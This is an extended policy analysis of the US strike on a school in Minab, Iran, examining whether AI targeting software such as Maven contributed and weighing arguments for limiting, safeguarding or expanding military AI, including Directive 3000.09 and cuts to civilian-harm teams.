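The first detailed explanation came in March from Albergotti (2026), whose *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the base had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built over decades. Analysts, they said, had missed subtle changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. Investigators looked into AI models and other software, and officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. That investigation went further than the civilian-harm assessments Airwars had read, which did not examine technology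 at all.

This account explains well how the false record arose and lasted, but it explains much less about why nobody caught it just before the war. According to Albergotti's sources, people usually review each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something seems odd, ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. The software check therefore happens only if someone is already suspicious, and anyone who believed the record would have had no reason to ask for it.

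Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software can compare far more images and documents than people can. That may be true of a system set up to look for schools. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven apparently had the wrong record and recommended the site anyway. Both accounts were early. Albergotti wrote in the third week of the war, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times stressed that the findings were preliminary.

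Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that asking whether AI was to blame misses the point, because the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets. US forces made similar mistakes without this technology, including the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. A study she cites, covering more than 2,000 incidents, found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. AI lets each operator attack more targets, so it can multiply errors from bad data, and a human in the loop may defer to it.

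Crootof proposes a process designed around the weaknesses of both people and software. The Pentagon began to build one in 2022, with about 166 staff and a plan to reduce civilian harm, but Hegseth later dismantled much of it. Crootof also proposes compensating civilians harmed by accident, partly to give armed forces a reason to learn from their mistakes. At present, the victims of an accident in war may have no legal remedy if nobody acted wilfully.

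Crootof's explanation fits the bypassed warnings and the missing civilian-harm review better than the account based on analysts' errors. It fits the database error less well. The 2019 note went astray before the 2022 programme began, and the school stayed on the list throughout the programme's roughly two years. The staff might have found the error eventually, but Bryant's description of the no-strike list suggests they still had much work left. It is also doubtful that the Vincennes was a case of automation bias, as Crootof claims, since the ship's recordings showed the crew acting against correct data.

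Bloomberg's sources are the only ones who directly allege overreliance on AI. They took part in the internal review, so they were probably better placed than Albergotti's sources to know what happened at Central Command. But they are anonymous, and the published summaries of their accounts do not give the number of staff involved or describe what those staff did. "Too much confidence" might mean that staff believed Maven had already checked the record against recent images, or that they had doubts but passed the target on because the list was long. Only the first is a mistaken belief about the software, but an organisation that forced its staff to do the second would also be relying on the software too much.

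Their account is slightly at odds with that of CNN's sources, who describe commanders receiving an automated warning and overriding it. Both could be true, perhaps of different people. But if the same officers accepted the recommendation and disregarded the alert, they seem to have accepted the output that let the work continue and ignored the one that would have slowed it down, rather than deferring to software in general. Training staff to be more sceptical of AI would do little to change that.

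Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company has an interest in saying so, but the statement could be correct in a narrow sense, because a platform that recommends a site listed as a "military facility" in the official database has not malfunctioned. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed in the war, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

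A platform could be designed to block recommendations of any target whose record is more than a few years old until someone attaches a recent image. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If the Pentagon never asked for this one, it is mostly responsible for the omission, though a supplier that knows how old the data is could also propose it.

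### Would the strike have happened without AI?

The school could quite possibly have been hit without AI. The record that wrongly listed it as part of the base existed before the war, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was one of the campaign's main targets. Planners using only spreadsheets would have had good reason to attack the base and would have found the same false record. Something similar happened in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

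AI may have mattered more to the pace of the attack. The opening assault hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of roughly 400 a day after the first day. Airwars found that the first days of the war involved more targets than the start of any recent US or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence, and that this made mistakes inevitable.

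A slower attack might have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the record. Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that morning that the country's schools were closing. If the missiles had hit the same building a day later, it would probably have been almost empty. So if Maven allowed Central Command to attack several hundred more targets on the first day, and the school was one of those additional targets, the software contributed to the deaths without making an error.

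The argument depends on whether a shorter first-day list would still have included the school and on how much of the pace was due to AI, and outsiders don't know either. The base mattered so much to the campaign that it seems likely to have made a shorter list, though perhaps not every building in it would have. Commanders decided how many targets to hit on the first day, and much of the list already existed. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the military had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran.

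The Pentagon's records could help establish whether overreliance was the cause. They should show whether Maven selected the building or only ranked it, how long anyone looked at it afterwards, and whether that person could see the alert about old data. It would also help to know how many of Maven's other recommendations the same staff rejected. If they rejected a fair number and missed this one, the wrong record is the better explanation. If they rejected almost none, Bloomberg's sources are probably right about overreliance, and the staff may have approved other mistaken targets that day besides the school.

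## Should armed forces use less AI in targeting and intelligence?

No published study shows whether targeting with AI kills more or fewer civilians per strike than targeting without it, so the evidence supports neither a complete ban nor confident expansion. The case for a limit is stronger, because several arguments, including some from supporters of AI, suggest that a headquarters shouldn't approve more targets than its staff can verify. Much of the other criticism concerns old records, missing staff and unpublished inquiries, which armed forces could fix without giving up the software.

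### Four positions

Writers on the subject take roughly four positions:

- Keep AI out of target selection. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer and member of a UN advisory body on AI, argues against relying on AI to identify, select or engage targets, because its faults are permanent.
- Restrict it to some tasks or a slower pace. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, writes that slowing down "becomes necessary" once human oversight is largely symbolic. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that gravely harms civilians.
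- Keep it, with stronger safeguards. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that allied governments should redesign oversight and agree now which judgements stay human.
- Expand it. This is the Pentagon's policy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a brief for the research centre CSET, want similar software in supply and air planning too.

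Viveros Álvarez still seems to accept some use of decision-support systems. The same article calls for legal reviews of these systems and for human judgement throughout any operation, and neither demand would make much sense if armed forces stopped using them.

Most of these proposals concern targeting and barely address intelligence, but it is hard to restrict one without the other. When software flags a vehicle in drone video, the flag is intelligence until someone decides to attack the vehicle, and then it becomes part of targeting. A ban on AI "target selection" would have to specify whether it covers such flags.

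### Twenty people against 2,000

The usual evidence for AI's value is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the comparison to a 2024 CSET study by Probasco. Sources disagree on the date of the 20-person effort. The new CSET brief gives 2022, CSIS refers to exercises in 2023 and 2024, and Feldstein gives 2020. Feldstein's date is probably wrong, since the corps first tried Maven in August 2020 and the test did not go especially well.

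The comparison is fairly convincing evidence of a saving in labour, which would be huge even if the true figure for 2003 were 500 people. But it shows little about quality, because the published accounts don't give the number of wrong targets or identify who among the 2,000 used to notice mistakes. If only one in twenty of them had checked other people's work, there would have been 100 checkers, five times as many people as in the whole new cell.

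Feldstein argues that Maven removed both wasteful delays, such as copying target data between spreadsheets, and deliberate checks, such as a sign-off before a target moved to the next stage. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) defends such "friction" because it gives people room to doubt and verify. The foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council by McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them.

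Feldstein supports the argument by writing that in 2024 the Pentagon aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or "one decision every 72 seconds". But 1,000 decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. The 72-second figure is correct only if 20 people share the work and each decides alone. The rate was also a goal, so it doesn't show how long officers took in Iran.

Supporters can also point to uses in which speed protects people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is a strong reason to keep AI in intelligence work, but limits on target nominations wouldn't affect cockpit warnings, so it is a weak argument against such limits.

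Strict rules, rather than slow staff work, sometimes delay the approval of targets. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalls planners saying in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he blames a rule that allowed attacks on some targets only if staff were completely certain that no civilians would be harmed. Better software might help staff meet such a rule sooner, but only a commander or a government can decide to relax it.

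The labour saving has been measured, though only roughly. The claim about lost checking time rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from Minab. Neither justifies a ban. A headquarters could keep the software and move some of the people it frees into verification. It would then work only as fast as those people could check. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see the software move information quickly may assume that hard judgements also need fewer people and less time.

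### Tired people and repeated errors

In making the case for AI, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that software doesn't need sleep and can read more than any staff. They also point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures still bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

Critics reply that software repeats the same mistake, while different people make different ones. Viveros Álvarez imagines a system that learns that enemy fighters misused one school bus and then treats all school buses as legitimate targets. An analyst who drew that conclusion would affect one shift's work, but a shared model could repeat the error at every headquarters that used it.

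The best answer is that a repeated error is also easier to fix. Once someone finds the fault, developers can correct every copy of the software, which nobody can do with a thousand analysts. But this depends on someone investigating the bad strikes and sharing the lessons. After Minab, Central Command reportedly shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers.

Both sides are mostly reasoning here. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Somalia, where Project Maven's vision models arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, gives these figures:

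| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The rest may be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a few more or fewer would change the comparison a good deal.

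Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". The special operators disconnected the first models because they worked so badly, so the software can't have influenced every later strike. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, and it is a good answer to anyone who says AI has already made US targeting more precise.

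A strike in Syria suggests that better detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. The Intercept version of Shabibi's article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

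If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People apparently took it for a threat. If the software had also missed the vehicle, the two men might have lived. A test of the model's accuracy would count this detection as a success, so better accuracy scores alone can't show that AI makes targeting safer.

Woodcock and Dorsey therefore object to asking whether AI outperforms error-prone people, because people and software produce the result together. The useful comparison is between a staff using AI at its actual working pace and a staff working without AI, usually more slowly. No armed force has published such a comparison. Until one does, the risk of repeated errors is a reason to cap the number of target nominations and investigate bad strikes quickly, but it doesn't show that a ban would save lives.

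### Rivals and the result in Iran

An armed force that gives up AI may lose to one that doesn't, and China is experimenting with decision-support systems. Deptula expects that in a war with China the United States would have to deal with thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. If so, a staff that can process only a few hundred would leave most of an invasion fleet untouched. This argument depends on predictions about a war that hasn't happened, but it is hard to dismiss.

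Critics respond by citing the war on Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says these forces achieved their military objectives by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Feldstein writes that Iran lost most of its senior leadership and suffered damage equal to 57 per cent of its yearly economic output.

But Feldstein also cites intelligence reports that Iran had regained use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had closed the strait, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) observed that the United States could strike targets across the country but couldn't guarantee the safety of ships there. Feldstein doesn't call the war a failure. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, is more critical, judging that the war achieved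 far less than the administration had promised. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla writes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

The war shows that striking more targets doesn't necessarily bring a better result. It doesn't prove that AI targeting failed, because the aims may have been out of reach for any bombing campaign, and a slower one might have achieved even less. But by the ceasefire, planners had largely run out of high-value targets, so there was little more to gain from finding targets faster. Continuing at the same pace would have meant attacking less important ones. Something similar may have happened in Gaza, where The Washington Post found that Israel used AI to generate new targets after exhausting the list it had compiled before the war.

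An armed force's measures of success can hide the problem. An essay in the New Statesman (2026) describes Pentagon officials who focus on the rate of attacks and the percentage of named targets hit. The missile in the Minab strike seems to have hit the building on the target list, so the strike was a success by those measures.

Summers explains that such measures leave out whether a lawful strike is wise. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or lose the support of local people, and a ranked list of lawful targets would not show those risks. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, now a retired Air Force general, was flying an F-16 to escort an Army convoy when it came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules permitted him to bomb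 the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians and could see that the fire was doing little damage. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

Rivalry with China is therefore a reason to own a fast system and train with it, but not to run it at full speed in every war. A government could allow a high tempo against an invasion fleet at sea and require slower review for buildings in a city. A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even in a war with China, relying on speed would bring "a much higher risk for civilians". A ban by one country would be riskier than this kind of limit. Feldstein warns that American and Israeli reliance on AI will push competitors to build their own weapons, but those competitors might not stop if the United States did.

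### Using AI to protect civilians

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) examines how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians. Their employer, the research organisation CNA (2022), explains that under the law of war, armed forces must not direct attacks at civilians and must take all feasible precautions to spare them. Debate about AI has mostly concerned the duty not to attack civilians and has neglected the duty to take precautions, which software might help armed forces to meet.

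Some of the proposed tools look practical. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, suggests no-strike lists that update automatically, faster assessments after a strike, and models of what happens to hospitals and water supplies when a strike cuts power. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, wants models that predict damage better by accounting for local building materials and terrain.

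Palantir has already built one such tool, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places around a proposed target. The user chooses the data, the distance and the number of checks, but the tool always searches the global no-strike list. Another Palantir program can search videos, news reports and social media posts for signs of civilians, and a person then confirms or rejects what it finds.

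At Minab, a check against only the outdated no-strike list might have missed the school, while one that included Iranian business listings could have found it. When a search finds nothing, officers also cannot tell from the result whether there is no school or just no record of one, so a poor check could make them more confident in a bad target.

Lewis has said that militaries rarely ask for features like these. A 2021 profile in AI Magazine suggests why. It reports that the military repeatedly told Lewis it needed no help with civilian casualties, even when they were rising. Spending seems to follow the same pattern, since Just Security's contributor puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget for AI at more than $13 billion but could find no programme or dedicated funds for protecting civilians. Deptula welcomes Palantir's checks but says he wouldn't use them in stopping an invasion of Taiwan, where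 he thinks they would not apply.

The case for protective AI rests on reasoning and demonstrations, since nobody has published a count of the lives such tools have saved. The low demand for them suggests that armed forces won't buy many unless a law, a budget or a commander requires it, though it doesn't show that the tools wouldn't work. A badly worded ban could also make things worse by prohibiting the use of AI to find schools that need protection, as well as its use to nominate targets. This argument therefore supports better procedures and funding for them. Officials who defend AI targeting because it could protect civilians should be able to say how much they are spending on that protection.

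### The loss of skill

If software does the analysis, analysts may forget how to do it. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, by two instructors at the US Army's staff college (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), draws on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions and reflecting on them. An officer who repeatedly defers to software gets less of this practice. In their view, more accurate software wouldn't prevent this harm, because it occurs even when the software is right. Philosophers call it "moral deskilling". Dobos and colleagues add that it could persist when soldiers return to civilian life, where they will face hard decisions without a machine to advise them.

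Ringquist and Thompson don't oppose using AI, and they think an officer who routinely ignores a tool that would improve decisions may lack prudence. Supporters of AI can also reply that some skills aren't worth preserving. Copying coordinates between spreadsheets doesn't make analysts wiser, and those who no longer have to do it can spend more time on judgement if their commanders let them.

The evidence that AI tools erode their users' skills is weak. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who hand over more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on critical thinking, but this correlation may arise because people who think less critically use the tools more. None of these sources measures the skills of targeting staff before and after Maven was introduced.

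A delayed effect is still plausible. Analysts who spent years comparing images by hand know what a barracks usually looks like from above, which helps them notice a wrong label. Their successors may only ever have confirmed labels that software proposed. Human review of those labels could work well for a decade and then get worse as the older analysts retire. There would also be too few analysts if an enemy disabled the software, since 20 people couldn't do the work of 2,000 by hand even if they remembered how.

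The risk of losing skills is a reason to train and practise regularly without the software, and perhaps to limit how far a headquarters may cut its staff. It would justify a ban only if the lost skills were worth more than everything the software adds, and nobody has shown that.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Critics also worry that AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. An attack on the wrong target may involve an analyst who left an error in a record, a developer who trained a model, a supplier who designed the screen and an officer who approved the strike, and each can blame another. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine. Viveros Álvarez expects commanders to avoid accountability by insisting that they believed the system was reliable.

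The law judges a commander partly by what was reasonable given the information available. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that if armed forces get used to approving targets quickly, a quick approval may start to look reasonable, and deaths that a slower check would have prevented may be treated as honest mistakes. They think legal responsibility would remain but be harder to assign.

Large organisations blurred responsibility long before AI. In 1999 military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the building in Belgrade. Software could make responsibility clearer, because a platform can record who opened a target folder, which sources they saw and how long they took, while officers passing around a slide presentation leave much less of a record. But records help only if someone outside the chain of command can read them. Central Command could not say whether AI had contributed to the strike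 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, and the Pentagon has not released its second review of Barisha or its findings on Minab.

These cases are better evidence of secrecy than of a problem specific to AI, so they support rules on record-keeping and disclosure. Hudson's proposal goes further, because a compulsory pause would also stop an armed force from using a faulty process while it investigates. Pausing every use of Maven in the middle of a war could endanger troops who depend on its warnings. A narrower pause would be easier to justify, for example on target nominations that rely on the same database as the mistaken strike, until someone has rechecked the records.

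### Do the systems amplify old failures?

Woodcock and Dorsey think the public debate about Minab focused too narrowly on whether AI mistook the school for a military building. They argue that AI amplifies existing failures. In their view, it helped turn an old error into a strike quickly, with fewer chances for anyone to catch the error, whether or not it misidentified the school itself.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary said the agency was supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but records went years without review and leaders accepted this. Iran alone had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and staff had fully developed only a small fraction of them. This is one person's account, but it fits what other officials have said about the target database.

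If 200,000 records needed review every five years, analysts would have to review 40,000 a year, or about 110 a day. Slowing the attacks would not get the reviews done. But a false record does no harm until someone acts on it, and a faster force acts on more false records before it can learn from the first mistake.

Some of Woodcock and Dorsey's figures for the pace in Iran are doubtful. They cite reports that forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, and that Grok, a language model made by xAI, generated 2,000 of these. But Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reported 5,500 US strikes in the first 11 days. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the first includes Israeli strikes. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since either pace was very fast.

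A supporter of AI could reply that a connected system also spreads corrections. If software had linked the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school to the targeting database, everyone who later opened the folder could have seen it. That is true, and Maven is supposed to be good at linking data. But it apparently hadn't linked the note to the database by February 2026, even though it could already recommend the building for attack.

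The amplification argument rests on one well-documented false record, some less certain testimony and much reasoning. It supports repairing the databases, which would help whether or not an armed force uses AI, and limiting target recommendations based on old records until then. Woodcock and Dorsey do not call for a ban.

### CSET's case for going beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the Pentagon could gain as much from AI elsewhere as it has in targeting. One of their two examples is ammunition supply. Maven lets artillery units attack targets faster, so they will run out of shells sooner unless resupply also speeds up. Software could track what each unit has fired, order replacements and plan the deliveries, much as parcel companies do.

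The other example is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's priorities into a day's flights. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the flights begin, because a late addition can mean reassigning aircraft, weapons and crews throughout the plan. Software could redo the schedule in minutes, so scheduling, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

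The main obstacle in both cases is data, not programming. A planner may find two F-35s that can carry the right missile and two pilots to fly them, but still have to contact the squadron to learn whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. Units often keep such information in their own spreadsheets.

Despite its title, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's brief *Beyond Targeting* doesn't suggest taking AI out of targeting, and the air tasking cycle itself includes developing targets and choosing weapons. They forecast savings on the scale of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 by extrapolating from Maven and from delivery companies, because the systems they describe don't exist yet.

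The ammunition example nevertheless supports restricting AI by task, although its source doesn't use it that way. A bad delivery plan can get soldiers killed, but a battery that receives the wrong shells will notice and can ask for others. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, and the mistake may never be discovered. An armed force that wanted to save labour at less risk to civilians could spend its next AI funds on supply.

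The air tasking proposal needs more caution. The 36 hours between locking the list and flying inconvenience planners, but they also give staff time to recheck targets. Albergotti's sources said staff usually do this 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If software lets a commander add a target three hours before take-off, staff must fit that review into three hours or skip it. A sensible rule would let planners change the aircraft and weapons as late as they like, but set a minimum review time for any new target that isn't an immediate threat.

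## Has the United States military cut back?

The US military has not cut back on AI in targeting. The number of Maven Smart System users doubled between January and September 2026, to more than 100,000. The clearest restrictions date from 2023, when two services limited commercial chatbots, mainly to protect sensitive data. The Pentagon has since given chatbots to nearly all its staff. The deepest cuts have been to the teams that worked to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon has removed Anthropic's models from Maven, but it now uses other companies' models for the same work.

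### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack something it shouldn't. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 because technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed. But its core stayed the same, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). DefenseScoop reported that the new version still left out cyber weapons, which other policies cover.

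Several of the directive's rules would suit decision-support software. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing. A rule like that would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who had to work out in their heads whether an aircraft was climbing. A panel of senior officials must also approve some highly autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

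The deputy defense secretary can waive most of this approval process for urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the process. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need approval, or those that did need it had received waivers.

The directive's main gap is software like Maven. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They think such systems have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that software preserves human judgement as long as a person makes the final decision.

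Suppose the Army puts the same vision model into a drone that searches an area and attacks any truck it finds, and into a mapping tool that marks 500 trucks for a staff officer, who approves them all in an afternoon. The directive governs only the drone, which may carry a single warhead, although a fault in the model could lead to far more wrong attacks through the mapping tool.

The directive doesn't seem to cover targeting software, because its categories depend on what a weapon does after someone activates it. A missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved isn't autonomous, however the officer got the coordinates. Members of the House Armed Services Committee apparently read the directive the same way, since they have proposed extending it to decision-support software. A lawyer might still count targeting software as part of a weapon system, because the Pentagon's definition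 includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs.

The law of war, the rules of engagement and targeting doctrine still apply to anyone who approves a strike with Maven's help. But these rules mostly govern the person who decides, and contain little about how the software should present its recommendations.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each attack involving an AI-generated target, and operators would have to review each such target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. The software would have to keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review it as they review weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system.

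The CSIS proposal would close the gap more completely, but it could be hard to apply. Developers may change Maven's software within weeks, and senior officials could hardly approve every version, so the Pentagon would probably rely on waivers. The memo's proposal is more practical, but someone would have to define what counts as a careful review, because staff reportedly reviewed the site in Minab several times without noticing that its record was wrong.

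### From "responsible" AI to "AI-first"

The Pentagon's general rules on AI cover decision-support systems. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two of these apply to users, who must exercise appropriate judgement and care, remain responsible for how they use AI, and understand the technology well enough for their role. The other three mostly concern developers and managers, who should limit unintended bias, test each system for defined uses and be able to switch it off.

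An analyst can follow these principles only with help from the organisation. To use appropriate care with a label on a satellite image, the analyst needs to know roughly how often such labels are wrong under current conditions. The principles don't specify who must supply that error rate or how much time the analyst should get.

On 9 January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. It launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that could waive internal rules that slowed adoption, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

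The memorandum discusses "responsible AI" mainly in connection with ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on their use. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that Hegseth's order requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2020 principles. In practice, users still have a duty to take care, but they are now also told, much more emphatically, to adopt AI quickly.

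President Trump extended this approach to all the national security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to speed up their use of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also replaces President Biden's 2024 memorandum. The framework issued with Biden's memorandum had required agencies to test high-impact AI, train its operators and keep people overseeing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the new memorandum as revoking some of Biden's restrictions.

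NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and gave agencies 120 days to develop a curriculum that teaches staff about AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. The course might help with overreliance if instructors used the system's real error rates. But the memorandum sets no specific limit on target recommendations, and most of its accountability section concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy.

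None of these documents sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum error rate for the software, but they don't prevent commanders from setting such limits. A headquarters could adopt every new model within a month and still require an hour's checking per target. It is not publicly known whether any headquarters does this.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm could have provided a check on targeting software, although its purpose was broader. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved it in August 2022, a year after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. It created about 166 positions, according to Crootof's article on Minab. Some of the new staff joined the regional commands, where they were to help planners understand who lived and worked around a target, and to investigate any later reports of harm. Others joined a new Civilian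 Protection Center of Excellence, which was to collect lessons and pass them on. Congress wrote the center into law, and in December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

The cuts began in 2025, under Hegseth. Former staff told the news organisation ProPublica in 2026 that about 200 people had worked on the programme and that roughly 90 per cent of that effort was gone, which would leave about 20 people across the whole military. The Pentagon has not published its own count. The former staff also said Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of positions to help with the war on Iran. The centre still exists because the Pentagon can't formally close it without Congress, but it reportedly does little.

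Even the full team at Central Command would have been too small to check every target. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the war's first 38 days, so ten people working ten hours a day could have spent about 17 minutes on each, and one person less than two. In practice, specialists would have skipped missile launchers in empty desert and concentrated on buildings in towns. Ten people might have done a reasonable job on the targets that most needed checking, but one person could have properly checked only a small fraction of them.

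These cuts matter for overreliance because the Pentagon was reducing an independent check on targeting while it expanded the software. A targeting analyst checks whether a building is on the list and whether the image matches, while a specialist in civilian harm tries to find out who is inside. The specialist may consult business listings, school websites or local contacts, which don't depend on the targeting database.

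Hegseth has long criticised rules that he thinks restrain soldiers too much, and he might well have made the same cuts without Maven. The cuts therefore do not prove that officials trusted AI to replace the specialists.

### Maven's growth

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said on 22 September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after the war on Iran began. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was extending the platform to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. Mazol attributed the demand to enthusiasm, saying people "want to sign up as quickly as they can" once they see what it does.

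The Pentagon has also made Maven harder to abandon. In 2025 it raised the ceiling on Maven's contract to more than $1 billion. The deputy defense secretary ordered that the platform become a program of record by 30 September 2026. Defense One reported that Maven has replaced several older data systems. A commander who wanted to stop using it might therefore have no familiar tool to go back to.

The number of users is a rough measure of reliance because it doesn't distinguish an officer who approves strikes from a clerk who opens the map once a month. Many new users probably have nothing to do with targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his job had shifted from tactical uses, which the military was already "really good at", towards supply chains for longer wars. If most of the new users work on supply chains, the number of users could double with little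 change in how targeting staff work.

Still, the officials' remarks give no sign that they want to slow down. Stanley called the combination of algorithms and operators "magic on the battlefield" and cited the 13,000 strikes as proof that AI worked at scale. Mazol's concern, according to Harper, was a shortage of secure computing power. The Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal.

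Some senior staff are also pushing their subordinates to use AI for ordinary office work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one unnamed official said nobody on their team could bring in a product without having run it through AI at least once, a rule meant to force people to learn. But such a rule rewards people for using the tool, not for finding its mistakes. A second official was less impressed and said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model.

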